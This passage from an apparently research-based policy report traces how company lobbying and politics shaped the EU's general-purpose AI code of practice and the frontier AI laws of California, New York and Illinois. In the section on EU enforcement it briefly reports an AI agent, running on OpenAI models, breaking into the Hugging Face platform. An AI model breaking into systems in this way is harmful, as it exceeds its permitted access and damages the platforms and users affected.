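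Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) wrote that companies that adopt the approved code may avoid scrutiny and penalties. Signing does not make a company immune, because following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. But Article 101 of the Act requires the Commission to take a company's commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine.

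According to the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the AI Office had the code drafted by 13 outside experts chosen for their expertise and independence, including a lack of financial interests. They included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake, and Rishi Bommasani, the lead author of the 2024 article on evidence-based AI policy. Since no developer wrote the text, companies had to persuade the experts or put pressure on officials and governments. Both the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, had to approve the result.

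### Who could talk to the drafters

In January 2025 Google complained to the Commission that model developers were "heavily outweighed by other stakeholders", which was true by headcount. *Coded for Privileged Access*, an April 2025 investigation by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory and the German organisation LobbyControl, reports that more than 1,000 parties had expressed interest in taking part and that the AI Office had approved nearly 400 organisations. Only a little over 30 companies were on the reported list for the provider workshops, and 15 of them were American.

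But those companies had much better access, because they could discuss the drafts directly with the Chairs. In the meetings open to everyone else, participants had to submit questions in advance through an online tool and vote on them, and the AI Office normally considered the top ten. Participants could not unmute themselves or use a chat, and some told Corporate Europe Observatory that organisers occasionally avoided controversial questions.

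According to the investigation's sources, nobody distributed the promised minutes of the provider workshops. The critics also had trouble finding each other. Nicole Pfister Fetz, secretary general of the European Writers' Council, asked for a full list of participants but didn't get one, so she wrote down the names she saw on screen and looked them up afterwards.

Deadlines were short for everyone. The second draft came out on 19 December 2024, and comments were due by 15 January. A large company could assign a team to the draft over the holidays, while many civil society organisations relied on one or two people for the whole process. Civil society organisations got their own workshop only after the third draft. Dinah van der Geest of the free-expression group Article 19 said the organisers told them at that point to expect only minor changes.

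The Commission later denied that technology companies had more access than others, but this is hard to accept because it had itself announced separate workshops for providers. It could more easily defend the workshops on the grounds that providers would have to carry out the code and knew which measures were workable. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain described the arrangement as a possible compromise, since the Act had not required the AI Office to include civil society.

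### The consultants

The AI Office also hired two consultancies, Wavestone from France and Intellera from Italy, and a Brussels think tank, the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), to support the process. They prepared meetings and collected questions. According to the investigation's sources, they also reviewed or summarised written feedback, which could affect the objections that busy drafters noticed.

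Wavestone, Intellera and CEPS all had ties to developers. Microsoft chose Wavestone in 2023 to help French companies adopt its Copilot assistant, and gave it a partner award the following year. Accenture, which works with Amazon, Google and Microsoft, bought Intellera in April 2024. CEPS's corporate members, which pay between €15,000 and €30,000 a year, included Apple, Amazon's cloud business, Google, Meta and Microsoft.

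These ties gave the consultants a reason to please the companies, but the investigation gives no example of a slanted summary. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the campaigners consulted, said that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest, though they may be a political problem.

In June 2025 the two groups complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU bodies. They argued that the Commission should have rejected contractors with a commercial interest in the rules, according to Kroet's *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*. Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025) reports that they also said the Commission had failed to respond to their concerns. No ruling on the complaint has been widely reported, so the conflict of interest remains an allegation. Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry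 into possible discrepancies* describes a separate case about energy data.

### Three provisions in four versions

The table follows three provisions that companies and their critics fought over.

| Version | Discrimination | Data bought or obtained from others | Outside evaluation of models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 November 2024 | One of six listed systemic risks | Copyright due diligence before a contract | Independent testing before release, with little detail |
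| 19 December 2024 | One of five risks that every signatory must assess | Seek assurances about copyright and check them | Required before release in specified cases; access for researchers afterwards |
| 11 March 2025 | Moved to a list for possible consideration | Ask whether web crawlers obeyed opt-outs | Still required before and after release |
| 10 July 2025 | An example of a wider type of risk, but not one of four specified risks | No separate measure | Required before release, with exceptions; access for evaluators afterwards |

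Some of the companies' requests are public because Germany's lobby register publishes papers that companies send to ministries and members of parliament. Lobbyregister's *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2025) shows that Microsoft wrote to the economy ministry on 10 February 2025, after the second draft, and on 8 April, after the third. Google sent papers to the finance ministry and to members of the Bundestag on 17 February, according to Lobbyregister's *Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards für KI-Modelle und Sicherstellung von internationaler Harmonisierung* (2025). These papers went to German politicians and officials rather than to the drafters. They show what the companies wanted and that they were lobbying national governments alongside the official consultation.

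### Discrimination

The first draft listed large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk, as the law firm Latham & Watkins noted. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights organisation, wanted a broader description. CDT (2024) objected to the qualifier "large-scale" because it might lead companies to neglect discrimination against small minorities, and to "illegal" because it was unclear how anti-discrimination law applied to these models. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* used both words but kept the risk on the mandatory list.

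Google and Microsoft argued, in identical wording, that examining the risk of discrimination should be optional, according to Corporate Europe Observatory, which had seen confidential papers the companies gave to member states. The third draft made this optional, requiring signatories to examine discrimination only if the risk was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

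The short papers in the German register do not mention discrimination, so the claim depends on the other papers the campaigners saw. Google's *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice* made the nearest request, for a list of risks that providers could effectively mitigate in the model itself. The investigation treats the identical wording as proof that the two companies coordinated. They may have, but both could also have copied a trade association's text.

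The change matches what the companies wanted and came soon after they asked for it, but the Act's definition of systemic risk could also explain it. The Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to high-impact capabilities, and much simpler software can also discriminate, for example when it sorts job applications. The second draft attributed discrimination to a model's "propensities", or tendencies, rather than its capabilities. A drafter who read the definition strictly could have moved discrimination off the list without prompting from Google. The AI Office had also warned in the second draft that the list might belong in its own guidelines instead.

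Critics read the Act differently. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) noted that the Act's introduction lists harmful bias and discrimination among the risks of these models. Members of the European Parliament complained to the Commission that the drafters were "completely reinterpreting and narrowing" a text legislators had agreed, according to ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of big tech* (2025).

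They also disagree about who should look for bias. A bank that uses a model to assess loan applications can test its own decisions, and it knows more than the developer about how it uses the model. But if a thousand companies build on the same model, one test by the developer could find a fault that each would otherwise have to discover separately.

The final code did not put discrimination back on the mandatory list of risks, which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, for which the code gives non-discrimination as an example. The German industry association Bitkom (2025) complained that the requirement for this kind of open-ended search had become stricter. Protection against discrimination is therefore weaker than in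 the December 2024 draft but probably a little stronger than in the March 2025 draft.

### Copyright checks on other people's data

A dataset that a developer buys or downloads may contain works that its compiler had no right to copy. The second draft required signatories acquiring a private dataset to make reasonable efforts to obtain assurances about the copyright status of its contents and whether the seller had lawful access to them. Signatories also had to check that these assurances were plausible. If they lacked good assurances, they had to examine a description of the dataset and random samples. The drafters specified that signatories did not have to check every work.

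Microsoft wanted to delete this measure and a separate one on lawful access. It argued in *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft* that the two would reverse the burden of proof by making providers show that they comply. Google said that unclear due diligence requirements would create a large liability risk, and asked for a duty of "reasonable efforts".

According to Slaughter and May's *Copyright and the third draft of the EU GPAI Code*, the third draft required signatories only to make reasonable efforts to get "adequate information" about whether a dataset compiler's web crawlers had respected robots.txt, the file in which a website tells automated programs what they may visit. The second draft had already used the phrase "reasonable efforts", so the wording may not be a concession to Google, although it looks like one.

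The third draft changed the information that a developer had to seek. Under the second draft, a developer acquiring a collection of books that someone had downloaded from a pirate library would have asked whether the seller had lawful access to them. Under the third, it would have asked about crawlers instead, even though crawlers might have had nothing to do with how the seller got the books.

The drafters' introduction to the third draft's copyright section, *Commitments by Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), describes it as simpler and clearer with the core elements kept, but this description is too generous about the section's treatment of third-party data.

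The final copyright chapter has five measures, according to the European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2025). The third draft had six, including one on third-party data that the drafters removed. Microsoft thus got one of the two deletions it requested, but signatories must still copy only lawfully accessible works when they crawl the web. As with discrimination, the drafters may have decided that the measure went beyond the Act, which requires a copyright policy and respect for opt-outs but does not mention purchased datasets.

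Signatories also no longer had to publish a summary of their copyright policy, as Communia (2025), an association that promotes the public domain, pointed out. The final code only encourages them to do so. The second draft had one measure requiring best efforts to stop models from reproducing protected works and another requiring a ban on infringing uses in the provider's terms. The drafters merged the two, and the final code still contains the ban. The investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory is therefore misleading when it says that a ban on "copyright infringing uses of the model" became a promise of reasonable efforts.

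The economic think tank Bruegel (2025) thought even the third draft restricted access to training material unnecessarily. If that is right, some of these changes served the public as well as the developers, because better training data can produce more useful models. Writers who want to know whether a developer used their books would judge the changes differently.

### Outside evaluation

Companies had less success resisting outside evaluation of their models. After the first draft, some participants asked for stricter rules, while others wanted evaluation to be entirely voluntary. The second draft required an outside assessment before release if the provider could not show that its model posed no more risk than models already on the EU market, or if it lacked the expertise to assess the risk itself. A provider that could not find a qualified assessor after a good-faith search could rely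 on its own staff and explain why.

In a note beneath the text, the drafters explained that providers had told them there were still few qualified assessors and that a strict mandate could become a system of pre-approval. Other participants had insisted on mandatory testing. The drafters therefore kept the assessment duty compulsory but limited it to certain cases and let providers disagree with an assessor's recommendations. The providers' objections clearly affected the wording, and outsiders could check the claim that assessors were scarce, for example by counting the organisations able to test a frontier model for biological risks.

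The second draft also required access for independent researchers after release, with access within 30 days of a request as one performance indicator. In February, Microsoft objected to "non-restrictive" access and to giving evaluators engineering support and computing budgets. Google opposed mandatory third-party risk assessments. In April, Microsoft asked the drafters in *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* to encourage outside assessment rather than require it, noting that the Act's introduction allows either internal or external testing.

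The drafters refused to make independent evaluation voluntary. Under the final code, a signatory must have independent evaluators test a model before release unless the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already passed an assessment, or the signatory cannot find a qualified evaluator. It must also give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access after release. Microsoft also asked in its April paper that harmful manipulation be taken off the mandatory list of risks because it depends heavily on how companies deploy a model. The drafters rejected that request too.

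A source at an AI governance organisation told the campaigners that the industry's resistance to outside evaluation was "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright". Companies may have won more than they did on evaluation because they pushed harder on copyright, though the Act also gave the drafters a weaker legal basis for checks on purchased data than for assessing systemic risks.

### How far the evidence supports the campaigners

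The April 2025 investigation concluded that large technology companies had successfully lobbied for a much weaker code. Industry statements support part of this. Twelve digital associations called the third draft "an encouraging - but still insufficient - step in the right direction" in a letter quoted in Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden*. Bitkom found the final text simpler and closer to the Act than the first drafts. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association whose members include Microsoft, welcomed the text's flexibility and protection of trade secrets, according to Agence Europe's *BSA on Improvements to the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025).

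Companies also got the performance indicators removed, which had given officials specific ways to check whether a signatory was keeping its commitments. Google had argued that the indicators created perverse incentives and would distract staff from safety work. The third draft had none, and the drafters told participants not to expect any in the final version. They had described the earlier indicators as preliminary, however, so some would probably have been dropped anyway.

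The investigation has several weaknesses, and the main one is that it does not establish why the drafters made the changes. Corporate Europe Observatory campaigns against corporate influence, and many of its sources are anonymous. The investigation concentrates on provisions that became weaker. It also appeared before the final text, so it could not report that the mandatory evaluations had survived. The Commission did not answer the group's questions before publication.

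The changes may instead have been a response to political pressure. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, between the second and third drafts, US Vice President JD Vance warned that EU regulation could "kill" the technology. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for the code, promised that it would not add "any extra burden". The drafters might have loosened the text to suit the Commission even if no company had written to them. But Meta and Google had criticised the code a week before Virkkunen's promise, so some of the political pressure may have come from the companies.

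A letter from the US government's Mission to the EU is less relevant to these changes because it could have affected only the last round. Kroet (2025), in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, reported in late April that the Mission had pushed back against the code. By then the third draft was more than a month old.

Companies said the drafters were adding to the law. Google complained that the second draft revived ideas legislators had debated and rejected. CCIA Europe, the European branch of the technology trade association, thought the second draft was worse than the first in critical areas. The drafters added detail in December and removed much of it in March, so the code did not become looser with every draft.

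### The power to refuse

Developers that operate in the EU must comply with the AI Act, but they can refuse to sign the code. After the second draft, CCIA Europe (2024) warned that developers' adherence was "seriously at risk without major improvements". Meta's top lobbyist said the company would not sign without significant changes, and Google also expressed doubts.

Such threats matter because the code would achieve little without signatures. Suppose two of the six leading developers would sign a code with ten strong measures, but all six would sign one with eight. The eight-measure code would produce 48 commitments and the ten-measure code 20, so even a drafter who cares only about safety might give up two measures. A civil society representative told the campaigners that the drafters wanted to give companies "enough to get them to sign".

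The example exaggerates the companies' power, because a company that refuses to sign must still prove that it complies with the Act. Article 56 also allowed the Commission to impose common rules itself if the experts failed to finish an adequate code by August 2025. Refusing also becomes less attractive as rivals sign, since the remaining companies stand out.

Civil society groups could threaten to leave too, and Reporters Without Borders did. But the code could take effect without them, and some groups stayed because they feared the minimum standards would drop further if they left.

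The experts delivered the final code in July 2025, after missing a May deadline, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*. Meta refused to sign. Brussels Signal's *Unlike Meta, Google signs EU AI code of practice* (2025) reported that Meta's global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. According to Agence Europe's *Google and xAI announce they will adhere to AI Code of Practice*, Google signed because it thought the final version came closer to supporting Europe's economic goals, though it still had concerns. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

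Meta's refusal shows that the developers did not get everything they wanted. It doesn't show that the code is strict, since a company might also reject a mild code to keep its legal options open. xAI's decision is more informative, because the company accepted the chapter that requires outside evaluation but rejected the chapters on copyright and transparency. xAI found the copyright terms harder to accept, even after the drafters had softened them, than the safety duties the drafters had kept.

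### Since enforcement began

Providers' duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate or fine providers until 2 August 2026. By then the signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Meta had still not signed. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A small staff makes the code more valuable to the Commission, because officials can check signatories against one set of commitments instead of working out a separate approach for each company.

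Days before the Commission's new powers took effect, an AI agent running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI had signed the whole code. The incident shows that signing does not prevent such events, though one incident cannot show whether the code reduces their risk. An association of small European technology companies criticised the EU for saying nothing about it. Researchers and civil society groups urged the Commission to use its powers early, and one of the organisers, Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, said that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years.

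The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data and had not joined informal talks with the office. In it, the office also asked how they comply with EU copyright rules. The Act itself requires the summaries, so the weaker copyright terms in the code did not release anyone from that duty.

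The other set covered safety and security, including independent external evaluations. Its recipients included developers of some of the most advanced models. The answers could show how often signatories have relied on the exception for companies that cannot find a qualified evaluator. If most have relied on it, the duty to obtain external evaluations, which Microsoft and Google failed to remove, may have changed little in practice.

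## What changed in California's and New York's frontier AI laws

State legislatures rarely explain their amendments as the EU's drafters did, so readers have to compare versions of a bill and check whether anyone requested the changes in a letter. California's SB 1047 suits this method because Anthropic sent legislators a detailed list of requests three weeks before they amended the bill. Before the amendments, State Senator Scott Wiener's bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, hire an outside auditor every year and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon.

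### Anthropic's requests and the August amendments

In its letter of 23 July 2024, Anthropic (2024) promised to support the bill if legislators made all the changes it proposed. It mainly objected to penalties for companies that had not caused any harm. Anthropic argued that nobody knew which safety measures worked best, so the state might insist on the wrong ones. Even after months of drafting its own safety policy, it found many ambiguities when it first applied the policy to a product. It wanted each company to write its own plan and to share liability if a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe.

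Wiener's amendments followed on 15 August. Calvin listed them in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. The table compares eleven of Anthropic's requests with that list and with the bill's final text, *Senate Bill No. 1047* (California Legislature, 2024).

| Anthropic's request | Result |
|---|---|
| Drop uniform pricing for computing power and models | Dropped |
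| Let courts consider the quality of a company's safety plan when judging whether it took reasonable care | Added |
| Remove references to perjury | Removed |
| Have companies publish redacted safety plans instead of filing them with a new agency | Adopted, with a copy to the Attorney General |
| Abolish the proposed Frontier Model Division | Abolished, but an existing agency took over its main powers |
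| Narrow enforcement before harm occurs | Fines mostly limited to harm or imminent risk; court orders still available for any violation |
| Relax the rules on documenting tests | Records due before release instead of before training, but still detailed enough for others to repeat the tests |
| Drop identity checks on large cloud customers | Kept |
| Protect whistleblowers only if they report false statements or breaches of the safety plan | Broader protection kept |
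| Allow 15 days to report a safety incident | 72-hour deadline kept |
| Remove the catch-all category of critical harm | Kept |

Anthropic got four of these requests in full, three in part and four not at all. Anthropic (2024) likewise described the amended bill as "halfway" between the original and the version Anthropic wanted, in a second letter sent to Governor Gavin Newsom on 21 August.

The timing suggests that Anthropic influenced the amendments, and the Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that Wiener said they took the company's concerns into account. But others wanted some of the same changes, and Calvin attributed the removal of the uniform pricing requirement to feedback from startups as well as larger companies. The clause on safety plans is better evidence of Anthropic's influence, because few companies would think of asking courts to consider the quality of a safety plan, while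 many might complain about price controls. The final bill listed the quality of the plan first among four factors for judging reasonable care.

The amendments limited fines more than Anthropic had asked. Anthropic's proposal kept penalties for failing to carry out a safety plan or lying about one, so the state could have fined a developer that ignored its published plan even if the model it released caused no harm. Under the amended bill, the state could have fined a developer only if the violation caused harm or an imminent risk, although the Attorney General could have asked a court to order compliance. Anthropic's letter therefore can't fully explain this change.

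Some changes made the bill stricter. The Frontier Model Division would only have issued guidance for auditors, but the agency that replaced it could write binding rules for them. Auditors who knowingly misled the public would face fines. The expert board overseeing the agency grew from five members to nine. The final bill also started audits in 2026, instead of 2028 as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had proposed in June.

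Critics accused Wiener of weakening the bill under the direction of technology companies, according to ITPro's *Big tech is flexing its muscle*. Whether the public lost out depends largely on how well liability prevents disasters. Anthropic argued for liability on the grounds that developers know their own models best and would choose better precautions than a regulator if they had to pay for failure. This position went partly against its own interest, since Anthropic would have shared responsibility for some attacks by its customers. But a company can't pay more than it is worth. If an accident could cause $500 billion in damage and the developer is worth $50 billion, the developer bears at most a tenth of the loss and has too little reason to prevent it. Damages are also paid only after an accident, which is too late to help anyone who died in it.

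After the amendments, Anthropic told Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but that it was not certain, and it still objected to the 72-hour deadline and the identity checks. It also suggested that California could use guidance from the federal AI Safety Institute. That guidance would probably draw on the institute's work with companies including Anthropic, so developers could have influenced California's standards through the institute even after losing the argument over the bill's text.

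### OpenAI's opposition and the veto

OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener on the same day that Anthropic wrote to Newsom, but it did not ask for any particular amendment. Its main objection was to a state regulating frontier models at all, which no amendment could have resolved. It argued that the federal government should set the rules for these models because biological and nuclear risks were matters of national security. It also wrote that state agencies would compete with federal ones for scarce experts, and that the bill might drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California.

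OpenAI quoted members of Congress who shared its view. The House Science Committee Democrats (2024) had written two days earlier that the August amendments improved the bill but left substantial problems. Newsom thus faced pressure from both companies and senior politicians in his own party. These pressures are hard to separate because the politicians may have listened to companies, and OpenAI used the politicians' letters to support its own case.

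Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. OpenAI got the result it wanted, but in his veto message Newsom (2024) rejected its main argument. He wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act. He objected that the bill singled out large models without considering how people used them, since a small specialised model might be just as dangerous and a large one might only perform basic tasks. He also wanted rules based more firmly on evidence about how AI was developing.

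These reasons do not explain Newsom's next decision very well. Exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, he signed SB 53, which also identifies models by computing power and gives its heaviest duties to companies with large revenues. If he had vetoed SB 1047 mainly because it ignored small models, he should have disliked SB 53 too. He more likely signed SB 53 because its duties were lighter. That fits the view that industry opposition mattered in 2024, but he could also have wanted to begin with modest duties because he doubted the evidence for stronger ones.

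### The expert working group

In September 2024 Newsom asked three experts to recommend a better approach: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) set out their conclusions. Rishi Bommasani, a lead writer of the report, and Yoshua Bengio, who reviewed the draft, were also among the experts who drafted the EU's code.

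The group published its draft on 18 March 2025 after review by 24 named people, most of them academics and none listed as working for a frontier developer. It then invited outside comments and received more than 60 submissions, with at least a quarter each from academia, industry and civil society. This process was closer to the mixed committee that Belgian citizens preferred in Beyers and Arras's experiment than to the EU's separate workshops for providers.

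The group had no legal duty to respond to anyone, but it included a section on the feedback in its final report, published on 17 June. It dealt separately with points needing clarification, substantive criticisms, ideas for later research and changes to the text, and it reprinted the feedback form in an appendix. Commenters therefore got more of an explanation than those who answered the White House's request for input on its AI Action Plan a few months earlier.

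Bommasani and colleagues recommended a "trust but verify" policy but did not endorse any bill. Under this policy, companies would disclose how they manage risks and others could check those disclosures. To make checking possible, they favoured whistleblower protection, outside evaluation and a system for reporting harmful incidents. They also wanted lawmakers to be able to revise the thresholds that determine which companies a law covers.

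The California Report on Frontier AI Policy counted simulations, tests by people trying to break a model, and the history of other industries as evidence, as well as past accidents. By that standard, a company in the dispute over evidence-based policy could no longer defeat a proposal simply by pointing out that no catastrophe had happened yet. The report also gave Newsom the independent basis he had said SB 1047 lacked.

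### How the report's ideas entered SB 53

The Office of Senator Scott Wiener described SB 53 as enacting the group's recommendations. Supporters, quoted by the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025), matched its main provisions to passages in the report:

- The report called for transparency about risks and the measures taken against them. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it.
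- It called for disclosure of tests before release. SB 53 requires a public report on each new frontier model, and large developers must include their assessments of catastrophic risk.
- It favoured compulsory incident reports from developers and voluntary ones from users. SB 53 provides for both.
- It suggested protecting whistleblowers who report dangers that break no existing law. SB 53 protects employees who report a catastrophic risk even if their employer has complied with the bill.

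California's law does not require independent audits. In July 2025 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) added a requirement for annual outside audits, citing the working group. Auditors would have checked whether developers followed their own safety plans, starting in 2030 to give an auditing industry time to grow. By September the bill no longer included this requirement. Developers must still describe how they use outside assessors, but a developer that uses none can comply by saying so.

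Other changes over the same two months were mixed. The committee had proposed to cover only developers with more than $100 million in annual revenue. The September version raised the figure to $500 million for the main duties but gave smaller frontier developers some lighter ones. It also lowered the threshold for a catastrophic risk from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50. It dropped a proposal to let the Attorney General redefine which developers the law covered. Instead, the Department of Technology may recommend changes, which the legislature does not have to adopt.

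These versions show when legislators removed the audits, but not who persuaded them to. Trade associations had a motive, because in July the California Chamber of Commerce and a coalition of technology groups opposed the bill unless legislators amended it. But the Chamber, TechNet and the Business Software Alliance were still listed as opponents in September, so if legislators removed the audits to win them over, it didn't work. Cost or a shortage of qualified auditors could also explain the decision.

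The published arguments are a poor guide to what people thought of the final bill, because some opponents and supporters were apparently writing about earlier versions. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, objected to a threshold based on $100 million of computing costs, but the September bill used revenue. Supporters praised the Attorney General's power to redefine covered developers, which the September bill no longer included.

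No frontier developer appears on the list of SB 53's supporters and opponents that legislative staff verified on 9 September. Anthropic nonetheless endorsed the bill publicly that month, with good reason, since it contains much of what the company had requested in 2024. Companies write their own safety frameworks, and no new regulator approves them. The state can fine a large developer for failing to publish its framework, breaking it or making false statements about it. Anthropic had proposed almost the same list of offences. Developers also got 15 days to report most incidents, the deadline that legislators had refused in SB 1047.

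SB 53 has no provision for shared liability for catastrophes, which Anthropic had called the core of its plan in 2024. Developers therefore gained the freedom to design their own safety measures without the additional liability that Anthropic had offered to accept in return.

Developers also face much smaller fines under SB 53 than they would have under SB 1047. SB 1047 capped the fine for a first violation at 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, so $1 billion of computing could have led to a $100 million fine. SB 53's maximum is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. But the state can impose SB 53's fines before anyone is harmed, which the amended SB 1047 mostly did not allow.

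Anthropic may have influenced SB 53, but the resemblance does not prove it. Several developers had already published safety frameworks, and an academic group looking for a workable rule could have recommended such frameworks without any company's advice. The bill's supporters said it required little beyond what companies already did voluntarily. If they were right, Anthropic's endorsement is weak evidence that the law is strict. SB 53 does, however, prevent a company from quietly abandoning its commitments.

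### New York's original and amended laws

New York's legislature passed the first version of the RAISE Act in June 2025, before California had finished SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it late that year. On 27 March 2026 she signed a new version, the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which repeals and replaces the original article in full.

| Provision | RAISE Act, June 2025 | RAISE Act, March 2026 | California's SB 53 |
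|---|---|---|---|
| Test for a large developer | Computing power | More than $500 million in annual revenue | More than $500 million in annual revenue |
| Release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Banned | No ban | No ban |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million per violation |
| Deadline for most incident reports | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days |

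Removing the ban was probably the largest change. Under the first version, the state could have argued that a developer should not have released a model even if it had followed its own plan. Under the replacement, a large developer must review its risk assessments when it decides whether to release a model, but it makes that decision itself. It breaks the law if it misleads the public about the risk or fails to follow its framework, but a company with a weak framework could comply and still release a dangerous model.

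Companies could defend this change by arguing that "unreasonable risk" is vague. A developer might test a model for months and still not know whether a court would agree with its judgment. But courts routinely decide what is reasonable in ordinary accident cases, and Anthropic had itself proposed a reasonable care standard for cases in which a catastrophe had happened. The standard is harder to apply before an accident, when there is no injury to examine and experts disagree about the danger.

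The new test for large developers uses revenue, which is easier for an outsider to check than spending on computing power, and it spares small companies. But it also exempts from the heavier duties a startup that has raised several billion dollars and trained a frontier model but sold very little. Such a company could pose as much danger as an established rival.

The change on audits is harder to trace. Bommasani and colleagues listed New York among the states considering annual outside audits in early 2025, but the law of March 2026 does not require them. It only requires large developers to explain how they use third parties and to summarise how much outside evaluators took part in assessing each model. The audit requirement may have been removed before the June vote, so its absence is not clear evidence of what Hochul wanted.

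The amended RAISE Act kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents but defines an incident narrowly. Under SB 1047, a developer would have had to report the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, if the theft increased the risk of critical harm. The amended RAISE Act counts theft as an incident only if it results in death or injury. If thieves copied a model but had not yet used it, the developer would not have to report the theft under that definition, and officials might not learn of it until the best time to act had passed.

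### Why New York changed its law

For New York, the main evidence is which provisions changed and which did not. A bill's text does not show who asked for an amendment, and New York has no document like Anthropic's 2024 letter that would let readers match each change to a request.

Company pressure could explain the lower fines, the removal of the ban and the later start date of January 2027, but it explains other provisions less well. New York kept the deadline that Anthropic had said would distract people dealing with an incident. It also requires large developers to register with a new state office every two years, disclose their main owners and pay a share of the office's costs. Companies that controlled the amendments would be unlikely to have asked for a regulator they had to fund. Morrison Foerster notes that SB 53 has no such scheme.

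New York's wish to match California explains more of the pattern. The two laws use the same revenue test and require identical safety frameworks and reports. When Newsom signed SB 53, he called it a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Bommasani and colleagues had also recommended that states work towards similar rules to reduce the burden on developers. The remaining differences, such as the deadline and the $3 million fine for repeat violations, suggest that New York started from California's law and kept a few of its own priorities.

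Industry could still have influenced New York's law even if the state was only matching California. If developers helped weaken SB 53, New York would have copied the weaker terms even without any lobbying there. Only drafts, letters or testimony from the people who negotiated the amendments could show how much company pressure and the wish to match California each contributed.

The threat that Congress or the president would override state AI laws may also have influenced New York's amendments, since a law that matched California's would be harder to portray as part of a patchwork of state laws. The amended act lets the new office accept compliance with an equivalent federal incident-reporting rule in place of New York's. But a governor worried mainly about federal override would have had little reason to add registration and fees.

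Clearer drafting explains some of the smaller changes. The new version specifies that a fall in a company's share value does not count as property damage, so a stock market reaction alone cannot turn an incident into a billion-dollar catastrophe. Clearer drafting cannot explain the 90% cut in fines, because the original figures were already clear.

Most plausibly, the text of New York's law came from California's, and Hochul preferred it to the stricter bill awaiting her signature. How far companies shaped that preference is unknown. Carpenter's test for capture is therefore not met, because evidence about cause is lacking, even if the public lost something when the ban was removed.

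### Signs that the weaker rules may not last

Developers avoided an outside audit requirement in California, but Illinois later adopted one, which suggests that they had not gained lasting control over state AI laws. SB 315, enacted in July 2026, requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. The audits will start two years earlier than the California committee had proposed in 2025. Morrison Foerster described SB 315 at the time as the first state law with such a requirement.

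The Illinois law also weakens the argument that audits were impossible because there were too few auditors. Requiring audits gives people a reason to become auditors, and legislators can allow time for the industry to grow. Developers sell the same models across the country, so a fault found in an Illinois audit could lead to a fix that also protects people in California and New York.

A developer that chooses and pays its own auditor may still look for a lenient one, which is why SB 1047 would have given the state power to write binding rules for auditors. An audit that only checks whether a company followed its own plan also cannot make up for a weak plan. The first Illinois audits will be better evidence of how much the duty demands than its presence in the statute.

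New York may also tighten its law, which it amended in March 2026. A proposal for a "RAISE Act 2.0" appeared that November, before the amended act had taken effect. It has not passed, and developers can seek changes to it as they did with SB 1047. They can also challenge a law in court after it is enacted, as in the suit over California's separate law on training data.

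## Testimony, requests for information and private drafts in Washington and London

Neither Congress nor the British Parliament has passed a general law on frontier AI, so researchers have no enacted clauses to trace to a developer's request. They can still study what developers advised, who else took part, and how much of this outsiders could see.

### Six Senate hearings

In 2023 and 2024 a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee held six hearings on the oversight of AI, at which 21 people testified over about 15 hours. The first three dealt with rules for AI in general, and the others with journalism, election deepfakes and the views of industry insiders. Rachel Leach studied these hearings in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*.

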